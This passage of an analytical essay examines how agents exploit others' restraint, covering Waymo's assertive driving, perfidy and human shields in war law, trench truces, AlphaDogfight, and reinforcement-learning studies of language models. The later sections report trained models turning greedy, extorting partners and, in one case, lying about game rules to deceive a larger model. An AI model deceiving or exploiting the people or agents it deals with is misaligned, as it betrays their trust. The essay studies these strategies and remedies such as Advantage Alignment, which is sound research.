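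Wilkins, in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, argues that the more aggressive driving undermines the safety case for the cars. The crash figures don't support this so far. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, also cites company figures of 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 93 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes involving pedestrians.

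In December 2025, when the company reported 100 million miles, its figure for serious injuries was 91 per cent. Most of the miles in the newer total were therefore driven after that, and the record did not get worse. This is only weak evidence about assertiveness, because the cars drive in several cities and Waymo constantly changes their software. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher quoted by Sataua, says the software changes are a reason not to draw firm conclusions from the totals.

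An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers, with 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people would report to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). In San Francisco the reduction was only 35 per cent, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*. But according to CBT News' *Waymo's driverless cars crash 68% less than humans, IIHS study finds*, the study covers 2021 to 2024, so it measures the cars from before the change.

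Crash counts also leave out people who had to jump back or brake hard. A CNN investigation, summarized in Maxwell's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026), found both a good crash record and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

According to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026 because they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. The department also cited a car that tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic. The ban is therefore not evidence against the assertive style.

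### Is a small credible threat acceptable?

A defender of the threat can point out that human drivers already pose a much larger one than a machine would need to. If people would give up 3 million seconds to avoid a collision, a car that refuses to yield slightly more than once in a million encounters should make them wait. If everybody waits, nobody gets hurt and traffic flows.

But some people won't wait, because they haven't seen the car or can't stop in time. If this is true of one pedestrian in a hundred, the car would hit somebody about once in a hundred million encounters. Sataua reports that Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week. If each ride included four such encounters, the fleet would hit about one person a year because its designers had programmed it not to brake. That is a small number compared with the hundreds of injuries that Waymo says its cars have already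 prevented.

People who know about the threat and would otherwise exploit the car will wait, so the collisions will mainly involve people who weren't taking advantage of it. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a two-year-old who fell on a San Francisco crosswalk in front of a Waymo. Her father says the car stopped within 13 feet of her and nearly ran her over, while the company says it wouldn't have hit her. Neither claims that the car was driving assertively, but a child who has fallen can't respond to even a credible threat.

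Drivers would also find it hard to learn from experience that a car had a one-in-a-million chance of refusing to brake. A driver like Rojas could cut in front of Waymos every day for decades without seeing it happen. To influence people like her, the company would have to announce that its cars sometimes don't brake, or make them refuse much more often. If they refused 3 per cent of the time, as the first example requires, the same assumptions give 300 collisions in every million encounters.

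Soni and Fox propose replacing the collision with a milder and more frequent penalty, an invasion of the pedestrian's personal space. If a pedestrian dislikes a near miss as much as losing 10 seconds, and waiting takes 3 seconds, the car has to come uncomfortably close in more than 30 per cent of encounters to make waiting the better choice. This wouldn't require hitting anyone, but it would frighten many people, including some with the right of way, and the car would have to judge the distance correctly every time.

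A car can be assertive and still always brake for anybody who doesn't stop. It can set off promptly when its turn comes and keep going while others are still deciding. This resembles what Ludwick describes and seems clearly preferable to programming the car to refuse to yield. Its weakness is that determined people can call its bluff by not stopping, as three of Soni and Fox's participants did with the operator.

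Outside authorities could penalize those people, and a fine, unlike a collision, can be aimed at whoever broke the rule. Millard-Ball mentions stricter enforcement against jaywalkers, along with fences and fewer crosswalks, which would keep cars moving but make walking harder for everyone. Alternatively, he suggests, planners could give the busiest streets to pedestrians and require cars to drop passengers at the edge of the district.

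## Protected sites, truces and training rules in combat

A pedestrian who steps in front of a car that always brakes delays its passenger by a few seconds. Fighters can exploit an enemy's restraint in much the same way, by attacking under a white flag or hiding weapons among civilians, but other people may die as a result. The law of war forbids both tactics. Past wars offer some evidence about what sustains such rules, but there is much less evidence about trained combat agents.

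### Ruses and perfidy

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions whose text the United Nations publishes, forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. An act is perfidious under two conditions:

- It invites the adversary to believe that international law entitles them to protection, or obliges them to give it.
- Whoever does it intends to betray that belief.

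The article's examples include faking a surrender, a wound or civilian status. The Ukrainian Red Cross's *What Is Perfidy and Why Is It Prohibited under International Humanitarian Law?* describes a combatant who pretends to be wounded and then kills the person who comes to help.

The same article permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. A decoy tank misleads the enemy about where the real tanks are and would work just as well against an army with no scruples, whereas a false white flag works only on soldiers who hold their fire when somebody surrenders. The removal test separates the two, much as it does bluffing in poker and peeking at a neighbour's cards.

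In 2005, the International Committee of the Red Cross published a study of customary law, the rules that bind states through general practice even if they have signed no treaty. According to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, Rule 57 of the study allows ruses as long as they break no other rule of humanitarian law. Rule 65 prohibits perfidy in both civil wars and wars between states.

States don't agree on the exact boundary. CCDCOE's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, a page from a cyber defence centre linked to NATO, quotes the US military's view, from its manual, that abusing an enemy's confidence in this way to capture them may be lawful. Article 38 of the Protocol separately bans misusing the red cross or the flag of truce, even if nobody is hurt.

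Perfidy also harms people who were not involved, because it makes soldiers trust the next white flag less. Suppose a soldier counts their own death as nine times as bad as killing somebody who was really surrendering. If a share f of white flags are false, and trusting a false one is fatal, the expected harm is 9f from holding fire and 1 − f from shooting. Holding fire is better only while f is below 10 per cent. With 95 genuine flags and 5 false ones, the soldier holds fire. Seven more false flags raise f to 12 in 107, or about 11 per cent, so the soldier shoots, and all 95 people who meant to surrender are in danger.

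The law doesn't let soldiers make this calculation. Article 41 forbids attacking anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender and abstains from hostile acts. But frightened soldiers may make the calculation anyway, and people who expect to be shot while surrendering have less reason to surrender.

### Shields

Article 51(7) forbids using the presence or movements of civilians to make a place immune from attack or to shield military operations. Other articles forbid using medical aircraft to protect military targets, and using places of worship or historic monuments to support the military effort.

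Guns parked beside a crowded school are safer than guns in an open field only as long as the other side doesn't want to kill the children.

The ICRC's *Rule 97. Human Shields*, from its customary law study, notes that most examples in military manuals and official condemnations involve people taken to a military target. Fighters who operate in a city where civilians already live are harder to judge, because the ban depends on what the fighters are using the civilians' presence for.

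Shielding erodes trust, as false flags do. Soldiers who have found weapons behind several hospitals will be more suspicious of the next one, even if it contains only patients. Article 52(3) requires them to presume, in case of doubt, that a building normally used for civilian purposes is still civilian.

Under Article 51(8) of the Protocol, a violation by one side doesn't release the other from its obligations to civilians, and Article 51(6) bans attacks on civilians as reprisals. The required restraint is therefore close to unconditional, and a party that uses civilians as shields takes advantage of this. But an attack on a military target among civilians can still be lawful if the expected harm to them is not excessive compared with the military advantage.

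### Reciprocity between states

Older law depended more openly on reciprocity. Peeler, in *The Persistence of Reciprocity in International Humanitarian Law*, describes how states removed overt reciprocity when they updated the Geneva Conventions after the Second World War. They dropped the use of reprisals and a clause that made a treaty binding only if every party to the war had joined it.

Reciprocity may still matter in practice. *Reciprocity and the Law of War* (2009) argues that it strongly influences how states interpret and apply the rules, and that it can let them suspend observance after a breach. Morrow's *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009) goes further, arguing that international law works only to the extent that the parties can enforce it on themselves.

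The political scientist James Morrow had tested this idea on the historical record in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007). He found a mixed record of compliance, with three patterns that bear on exploitation:

- Reciprocity was stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty.
- Democracies that had ratified a treaty were more likely to comply with it. Ratification made no difference to the behavior of other states.
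- Compliance was lower on issues that gave individual soldiers more scope to commit violations.

The last pattern fits the theory of conditional restraint. When a government breaks a rule, the other side knows whom to retaliate against. It can't easily tell whether a few soldiers who break a rule were following a policy, so retaliation may punish a government that was trying to comply. However, these are correlations from past wars, and the states that ratify a treaty may be the ones that would have behaved better anyway.

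*Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's later book in The New Rambler, describes his example of how Germany treated prisoners of war. Germany and the western powers had ratified the relevant treaties but Russia had not, and Germany treated western prisoners far better than Russian ones. Reciprocity would predict this difference, but the example is weaker evidence for it if it refers to the Second World War, because Nazi racial ideology could explain much of the difference.

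### The trench truces

Restraint can also arise between enemies without a treaty. During the First World War, soldiers on parts of the Western Front stopped trying to kill the men in the opposite trench, a practice known as "live and let live". Axelrod's *Excerpts from The Evolution of Cooperation* draws on the sociologist Tony Ashworth's study of diaries and letters to argue that the two sides were in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

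The players were battalions of about a thousand men facing each other across 100 to 400 yards. Each could shoot to kill or deliberately miss. Shooting to kill was the better choice in the short run whatever the other side did, because weakening the enemy would help if a major battle came. But both battalions preferred mutual restraint to mutual killing. The payoffs rank in the same order as in the table of 5, 3, 1 and 0 points above.

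Truces often began around shared routines. For example, both sides fetched their rations after dark, and shelling the enemy's supply road would only have led the enemy to shell one's own. When commanders punished soldiers for arranging truces openly, the soldiers turned to wordless signals. In one sector, the British fired a gun at the same spot so regularly each evening that Germans crawled out to watch the shell burst.

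The restraint was conditional. When one side broke a truce, the other often fired back two or three shots for each one. German snipers shot holes in cottage walls to show what they could do. Battalions changed places about every eight days, so those leaving told the newcomers how the local truce worked. After a salvo landed during one truce, a German soldier climbed up to apologize and blamed "that damned Prussian artillery".

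The artillery was a weak point in the truces because the enemy's infantry couldn't easily hit back at it. Headquarters had even less reason to respect a truce. Allied commanders were fighting a war of attrition in which equal losses favored them, so for them one side's loss was the other's gain, as in the scoring of the simulated nuclear crises. But they couldn't tell which soldiers were missing their targets on purpose. One unit kept a coil of German barbed wire and sent in a piece whenever headquarters wanted proof of a patrol.

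Raids ended the truces between the trenches, according to Axelrod. Headquarters ordered groups of ten to two hundred men to attack enemy trenches, and prisoners or casualties proved that they had. Neither side could predict the next attack, and a desire for revenge replaced limited retaliation. The people who ordered the raids didn't suffer most of the retaliation. A combat agent would be in a similar position if its reward left out what the enemy might later do to people on its own side.

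Northcott and Alexandrova, in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, accept many of these details but reject the conclusion. Soldiers typically retaliated three times over, which is harsher than tit-for-tat. If both sides played tit-for-tat, there would be no breaches, yet breaches were common. By Ashworth's estimate, truces existed only about a quarter of the time, overwhelmingly between non-elite units. The model doesn't explain why most of the front had none. Northcott and Alexandrova think Ashworth's own history, which covers the different incentives of elite troops and gunners, already explains the truces better.

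Gelman (2008), in *Methodology as ideology*, makes the more basic objection that the soldiers generally weren't in a prisoner's dilemma, because cooperating immediately reduced their own risk. If so, a soldier who held fire gave up nothing and showed no restraint in the strict sense.

The two accounts may be more similar than they seem. Part of the immediate risk of shooting was that somebody would shoot back. Holding fire for that reason could count either as prudence or as avoiding punishment in the next round, depending partly on how long a round lasts. On either account, the quiet depended on the other side's ability to retaliate. The truces are good evidence that conditional restraint can survive between enemies, though not that it usually does.

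### Using a ceasefire to regroup

Parties can also exploit an opponent's restraint during a formal ceasefire. *Introducing the ETH/PRIO Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset* covers 2,202 ceasefires in 109 civil conflicts between 1989 and 2020 and records the purpose of each. About a fifth were short-term agreements for humanitarian reasons, such as delivering relief supplies or recovering the dead. In ETH Board's *Why conflict parties cease fighting*, Clayton, one of the researchers, says that parties also use ceasefires to rearm or to consolidate their control over an area.

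Rearming during a ceasefire isn't always exploitation, since neither side gains a lead if both replace their losses equally. But if one side was about to lose and survives because the other stopped attacking, its advantage depends on that restraint. Its rearming is then sheltering if the agreement allows it, and a unilateral violation if the agreement forbids it. Agreeing to a ceasefire only to prepare a surprise attack comes close to perfidy.

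We can't infer from the number of ceasefires how often parties use them to regroup, since a party that plans to do so has every reason to give a different purpose. Regrouping can also backfire. *Leniency in Civil Wars*, a study of rebel groups in Northeast India, found that truces with lenient conditions attracted recruits who wanted safety and comfort and had little commitment to the cause, which could weaken the group in the long run.

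### AlphaDogfight and the 500-foot rule

The best-known test of learned combat policies involves a different kind of rule. In August 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight teams fought simulated duels between F-16 fighter jets. The winning program, built by the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, by five fights to none.

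Heron's agent flew straight at its opponent while firing and turned away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity, a news organisation. In training, human pilots normally may not come within 500 feet of each other or face off directly. The distance prevents accidents. It also matters in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris. GTRI, the research institute behind one of the competing teams, describes head-on shots as difficult and not typical of fighter pilots.

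Most of the evidence suggests that Heron's agent was not exploiting an opponent who kept to the rules, though it looks that way. The agent had already shot down other programs 213 times and lost 16 times. Those programs didn't have to keep 500 feet away either, so its lead over them can't have come from their obeying that rule. It also turned away itself, whereas an agent that relied on its opponent's restraint would have left the opponent to turn away.

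*AlphaDogfight Trials*, the organizers' account (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), attributes the win over Banger to highly accurate shooting. It says that Banger used tactics like those F-16 pilots learn, and Verdict reports his remark that the AI wasn't limited by the doctrine pilots are taught. His training may have helped Heron's agent. However, Banger tried evasive manoeuvres after watching the earlier fights. They kept him alive longer, especially in the last fight, but he still lost without firing a shot. To find out how much his training mattered, the organizers would have had to compare pilots who kept the rule with pilots who had practised without it.

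The trials show that a learner won't follow a safety norm just because people do. If neither the reward nor the simulator penalizes close passes, the learner has no reason to avoid them. We can't conclude that the tactic would work in a real fight. DeMay and colleagues call the programs' perfect information about the state of the fight unrealistic, and Verdict quotes DARPA's program manager as saying the agent might have been "latching onto some weird digital artefact".

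Later tests suggest that developers can train agents to respect such rules. In September 2023, an AI-controlled F-16 flew against a human-piloted one over California, in what DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls the first test of its kind. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other and that the team had trained and tested the agents for compliance with combat training rules.

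Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the earlier simulations had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure, so the team added them before the flights. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* notes that DARPA reported no violations of the training rules. The head of the Air Force's test pilot school told Defense One (2024) that trust in this program means compliance.

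The results of the dogfights are classified, so we don't know how much the added rules hurt the AI's performance in combat. The aircraft had safety pilots aboard, and *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the test aircraft doesn't yet deal with non-cooperative adversaries or missions other than air-to-air combat. Good behavior in these flights is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would treat an enemy's restraint.

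### A learner in a marked zone

No published combat experiment shows a trained agent sheltering in a protected site, and the usual experiments could hardly reveal this behavior. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) finds that air-to-air combat, particularly dogfighting, is the most frequent task for learned agents, and a duel between two aircraft has no protected sites, such as hospitals, for an agent to use. An abstract game can still show why an agent would have an incentive to shelter in one.

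In a hypothetical game, a learner moves around a grid in which one square is a marked zone containing bystanders and the rest are open ground. On each turn, the learner gets 1 point for being alive. The opponent then fires at it if it is on open ground, but never fires into the zone. Each shot has a 10 per cent chance of hitting the learner, which ends the game. If the learner survives, it can move one square or stay. As in the earlier arithmetic, each turn counts for 0.9 times the one before.

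Staying on open ground forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 5.26 points, because the learner has only a 90 per cent chance of reaching each new turn. Staying in the zone is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Heading for the zone is worth 1 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.1 from one square away and 8.37 from two. The value keeps falling with distance but always stays above 5.26, so the learner does best to head for the zone however far away it starts.

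So a learner trained only to survive will settle in the zone. If the opponent treated the zone like any other square, staying there would be worth 5.26, and the advantage would disappear.

One remedy is to charge the learner c points for every turn it spends in the zone. Living there is then worth 10(1 − c), so the learner stays out if c is above about 0.47. The charge has to be larger if open ground is more dangerous:

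| Chance of a hit per turn on open ground | Value of staying on open ground | Charge that keeps the learner out |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.26 | above 0.47 |
| 25% | 3.08 | above 0.69 |
| 50% | 1.82 | above 0.82 |

A penalty of 0.5 would work in the first case but fail in the other two, where the learner has the most to gain from shelter. A penalty of 1 works in all three because it cancels the whole reward for surviving in the zone.

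The penalty must also apply to putting bystanders at risk, even if nobody hurts them. While the opponent holds its fire, no bystander is harmed, so a learner penalized only for actual injuries receives no penalty and stays where it is.

The other remedy is to make the opponent's restraint conditional. Suppose the opponent now fires into the zone on half of the turns the learner spends there, again with a 10 per cent chance of hitting the learner each time. The learner then has a 5 per cent chance of dying on each turn there, and living in the zone is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.95) = 6.90. That is still better than open ground, so the learner stays. It survives for 20 turns on average, and the opponent fires into the zone on ten of them. If each shot also has a 10 per cent chance of hitting a bystander, the opponent hits one bystander on average before the learner dies.

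If the opponent fires into the zone on every turn, the zone becomes only as dangerous as open ground, and the learner has no reason to prefer either. To drive the learner out, the opponent has to make the zone more dangerous than anywhere else on the grid. Threatening to do so might be enough if the learner believed it, but a learner that works by trial and error discovers the danger by coming under fire. Retaliation in the trenches fell mostly on soldiers who could stop shooting, whereas here it also falls on bystanders who can't make the learner leave.

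Penalizing the learning agent is clearly better for the bystanders, but only its trainer can do that. An opponent facing someone else's agent can only choose where to fire. The law of war restricts that choice to protect bystanders and makes it an offence to use them as shields, so the penalty is supposed to fall on the side that does so. This works only if someone can impose a sanction large enough to matter to the people who train and deploy the agent.

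## Language models trained by reward against cooperative partners

The learner on the grid began untrained, so it had no habits to lose. Language models have already learned from human writing and from people's ratings of their answers, and many start out fairly cooperative. In the Diplomacy games and nuclear crises above, general-purpose models played as released. If a developer trains such a model further and rewards it only for its own score, it can lose its cooperative habits.

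Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, using small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In each reinforcement learning step, a model played a batch of complete games against a copy of itself, and the copy changed along with the model.

### Three games

Each game lasts ten rounds. The first game is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The researchers called the moves A and B and never named the game, so that the models couldn't simply repeat what they had read about it.

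In the second, Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, and both can see all the values. Their combined total is highest when each item goes to the player who values it more.

Trust-and-Split, which the researchers invented, adds conversation and private information:

1. Each player gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other.
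2. Each player sends one message. Neither can tell who has the winning hand without learning the other's.
3. Both simultaneously ask for some of the ten coins. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests.
4. Both see the hands and the requests before the next round, so lies come out.

Suppose a cooperator asks for all ten coins with a winning hand and none with a losing one, while a greedy player always asks for ten. If each player wins half of the hands, their average scores per round are:

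| | Partner cooperates | Partner is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 50, 50 | 25, 52.5 |
| Agent is greedy | 52.5, 25 | 27.5, 27.5 |

The payoffs rank in the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma, but the incentive to defect is much smaller. A greedy player gains only 2.5 points a round over mutual cooperation, while its partner loses 25.

### From cooperation to greed

That small gain was enough to move every model family to the scores that constant greed earns in all three games. The change was clearest in the prisoner's dilemma, where all the models cooperated somewhat at first and then stopped. In the other two games, the Qwen models did better than greedy players for a while before their scores collapsed, while Llama and Gemma started with low scores and went straight to greed.

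In Split No-Comm, the trained agents asked for everything, including items they hardly valued. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other their hands honestly and then both asked for all ten coins. Lying would have gained them nothing, because the partner would have asked for all ten regardless of what it heard.

Piche and colleagues also trained cooperators, rewarding each agent for the sum of both scores, to see what a greedy agent does to a cooperative partner. In Trust-and-Split, two cooperators earned 49.9 each. When a greedy agent met a cooperator, it earned 50.6, 33 points more than the cooperator's 17.5. Two greedy agents earned 27.5 each, and neither had a lead because neither showed restraint the other could exploit.

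### Against larger models

The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, which they kept fixed. After roughly 50 training steps, the smaller model began to outscore the larger one in Trust-and-Split, and its lead kept growing.

The trained model had also learned to misstate the rules. When it held scissors and GPT-OSS held rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, that the coins were therefore worth more to it, and that GPT-OSS should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS accepted this, and in the example Piche and colleagues examined, it had reasoned about the arithmetic but not about whether the claim was true. A single training run against OpenAI's GPT-5 nano had the same result after about 150 steps.

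This comes close to perfidy, because the false claim only works on a partner that leaves coins to whoever values them more. A partner that always asked for ten coins would lose nothing by believing it. But GPT-OSS's losses came partly from inattention, since it also made a simple mistake about a children's game.

Both larger models date from 2025 and ran at low reasoning effort. A current model might well catch the lie. The larger models also couldn't learn from one game to the next, while the small model could try one approach after another over thousands of games. Anyone who can play against a company's deployed model has the same opportunity if that model is fixed.

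### What Advantage Alignment adds

Agents became greedy when each was rewarded for its own score, and anybody could exploit them when they were rewarded for the sum of the scores. Piche and colleagues wanted agents whose restraint depended on how the other party behaved, so they adapted Advantage Alignment, a method three of them had helped design for small neural networks.

It builds on a quantity called the advantage, which measures how much better than expected the agent's score turned out after a given action. Standard training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage in round t, A_t, with

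A_t + βγ B_t S_t.

Here B_t is the partner's advantage in the same round. S_t adds up the agent's own advantages from earlier rounds, with recent ones counting for more:

S_t = γA_(t−1) + γ²A_(t−2) + …

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, and β sets the strength of the added term. When β is zero, the method is the same as standard training.

As an invented example, suppose that a generous move costs the agent 1 and gains the partner 2, while a greedy move does the reverse. Let β be 1 and γ be 0.9. The learning signal then depends on how the agent has fared so far:

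| | Standard training | Earlier rounds went well (S = 2) | Earlier rounds went badly (S = −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous move | −1 | +2.6 | −4.6 |
| Greedy move | +1 | −2.6 | +4.6 |

Standard training always favours the greedy move. With the added term, training favours generosity when the agent has been doing well and greed when it has been doing badly, which is roughly tit-for-tat.

The method assumes that a partner tends to choose whatever it expects will score best. If the partner cooperated earlier, the agent probably did well, and a generous move now rewards the partner for that cooperation. If the partner was greedy, the agent's retaliation makes greed less rewarding. A partner that learns from its scores will therefore cooperate more.

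All of this depends on S_t reflecting how the partner behaved. In Trust-and-Split, a player who happens to draw winning hands scores well even against a greedy partner, and could learn to be generous for the wrong reason. The group-relative baseline removes most of this luck. The researchers play several games with the same random seed, so the players get the same hands in each, and then compare every game with the others in its group:

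advantage = score from this round on − average of the same figure in the other games.

If the scores in four such games are 40, 25, 25 and 10, the first game gets an advantage of 40 − 20 = 20, the middle two get 0, and the last gets 10 − 30 = −20. The usual alternative is to replay the conversation several times from every point, which would take far too much computation.

The agents also played half of their games against older versions of themselves, so that they would not adapt only to their latest version. The method requires the partner's rewards during training, but the finished agent does not need them to play.

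### How well the remedy works

These are the average scores per round, with the agent's first:

| | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Cooperator against greedy agent | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8, 109.8 | 41.6, 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment against greedy agent | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment against cooperator | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

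The Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and lost little to greedy ones. New agents trained to earn as much as possible against them learned to cooperate, whereas an agent trained the same way against GPT-OSS had learned to cheat it.

In the last row, the agents took more than their share when their partners cooperated unconditionally, because those partners never punished them for it. The agents show restraint in response to incentives, and they show less of it when a partner cannot or will not retaliate.

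Training is also unreliable. Two of the eight runs in Trust-and-Split ended in greed, which lowers the averages. If those two earned 27.5, the other six averaged about 46, close to the maximum of 50. Three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, broke down and produced malformed text. The original version for small networks may be fragile too. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) left it out of their tournament in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* because they could not reproduce its published results.

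When Piche and colleagues removed the added term, every run became greedy. Removing other parts of the method lowered scores in particular games. The score in Trust-and-Split fell from 41.3 to 27.0 without the group-relative baseline, and the score in Split No-Comm fell from 111.4 to 82.7 without the older partners. If β, the strength of the added term, is too large, an agent can increase the term by doing badly itself, since two negative numbers multiply to a positive one.

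Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat would take less compute than training one. This worked in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

### Extortion

Retaliation can also serve to enforce an unfair deal. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can force the two average scores into a fixed relation, whatever the other player does. With the usual payoffs, an extortioner can enforce

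extortioner's score − 1 = χ × (partner's score − 1).

The 1 is each player's payoff when both always defect, and χ is the extortion factor. At χ = 1 the split is fair, and tit-for-tat is one strategy that enforces it. At χ = 3, the extortioner gains three points above mutual defection for every point its partner gains.

The extortioner only has to remember the previous round. One strategy that enforces a factor of 3 cooperates with these probabilities:

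| Previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Suppose the partner always cooperates. Only the first and third rows then matter. If v is the long-run share of rounds in which both cooperate, it has to satisfy

v = (11/13)v + (7/26)(1 − v),

which gives v = 7/11. The partner earns 3 points in those rounds and nothing in the rest, for an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. The extortioner earns 3 in seven rounds out of eleven and 5 in the other four, for an average of 41/11, or about 3.73.

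The partner would do better under a fair deal, but it can't get one by defecting:

| Partner's strategy | Partner's score | Extortioner's score |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1.91 | 3.73 |
| Cooperates half the time, at random | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |

Tit-for-tat does badly because it answers each of the extortioner's defections with its own. Eventually both defect in the same round, and neither cooperates again. As long as the extortioner's strategy is fixed, the two players' scores rise and fall together, so the partner maximizes its own score by cooperating fully, which gives the extortioner an even higher score.

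The extortioner's lead passes the removal test, since it disappears if the partner stops cooperating. But the partner cooperates because doing so gives it the best outcome available, so it isn't showing restraint in the strict sense. Extortion exploits a partner's readiness to adapt, so it threatens selfish learners as well as considerate ones.

As the extortion factor χ grows, the extortioner's best score approaches 4.33 while the partner's approaches 1, so the partner gradually loses its reason to comply.

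A partner can also hold out by cooperating less if it thinks the extortioner might change its strategy. Moving from full cooperation to half lowers the partner's score by 0.39 points a round and the extortioner's by 1.16. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of money and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Holding out gains the partner nothing if the extortioner's strategy is fixed.

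Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, found that extortioners outscored each of their human opponents but earned less than generous players, because people resisted by refusing to cooperate fully. However, in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, where the games were long and the participants knew they were facing a computer, extortion earned more than generosity, and over half of the extortionate strategies ended above the score for mutual cooperation. People may have given in because holding out makes little sense against a program that won't change its strategy.

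### Learning to shape the partner

Press and Dyson used algebra to derive extortion strategies. Learning agents can find such strategies through opponent shaping, which means choosing actions to influence what the other party learns. Advantage Alignment is one opponent-shaping method, and most of the others have turned out to be good at exploitation.

An early example from 2018, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), produced the agents described earlier, which predicted their opponent's next update and learned tit-for-tat. But LOLA has to know how its opponent learns, looks only a step or so ahead, and assumes that the opponent isn't trying to shape it in return. That assumption leads to crashes when two LOLA agents play Chicken, because each drives straight on to teach the other to swerve. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) reports that they averaged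 −86 in a game where a crash scores −100.

Lu and colleagues' own method, M-FOS, treats the opponent's entire learning process as one long game. On each move, M-FOS chooses a strategy for a complete repeated game, and the opponent then updates itself. M-FOS's reward is the total over 100 such updates, so losing early can be worthwhile if the opponent learns something that benefits M-FOS later.

In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that M-FOS played, mutual cooperation is worth −1 a round and mutual defection −2. Against a naive learner, which treats its opponent as a fixed part of the environment, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and the learner −2.14. M-FOS began with tit-for-tat until the learner had become cooperative, then alternated between something like extortion and plain defection. The learner was always adjusting to a strategy that M-FOS had already dropped, so it did worse than if both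 had always defected. Pure extortion can't achieve this. Against an opponent that responded optimally each time, M-FOS settled on extortion of the kind Press and Dyson had described.

Training often seems to lead to extortion. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) reports that all the shaping methods it tested reached similar strategies in this game. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) found that Press and Dyson's formulas closely fitted the policies its agents learned, but not randomly chosen policies.

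### ShapeLLM

Garcia Segura and colleagues applied shaping to language models with a method called ShapeLLM. They used two copies of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. One copy, the naive learner, updates after every game of 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updates only after five games, so its reward includes the effects of its play on what the learner learns. The shaper's prompt contains the last round and a running count of each outcome.

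These are the average scores per round after training:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching Pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

Judging by the scores, the top payoff in this prisoner's dilemma was 4, not 5, so the shaper scored close to the maximum. Extortion would have given the shaper at most 3.67 and the opponent at least 1. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady to keep the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to zero. By then the opponent hardly ever defected, so it probably had few chances to learn that defecting would raise its score.

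Opponents that started out more cooperative scored slightly lower in the end. Those that initially cooperated about 75 per cent of the time finished with 0.01 points a round, compared with 0.07 for those that started at about 25 per cent. The shapers also exploited the more cooperative opponents faster.

Matching Pennies shows that shaping can work even when there is no restraint to exploit. One player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't, so the players have no reason to cooperate. The shaper won by making its opponent predictable, which is closer to skill than to exploiting restraint.

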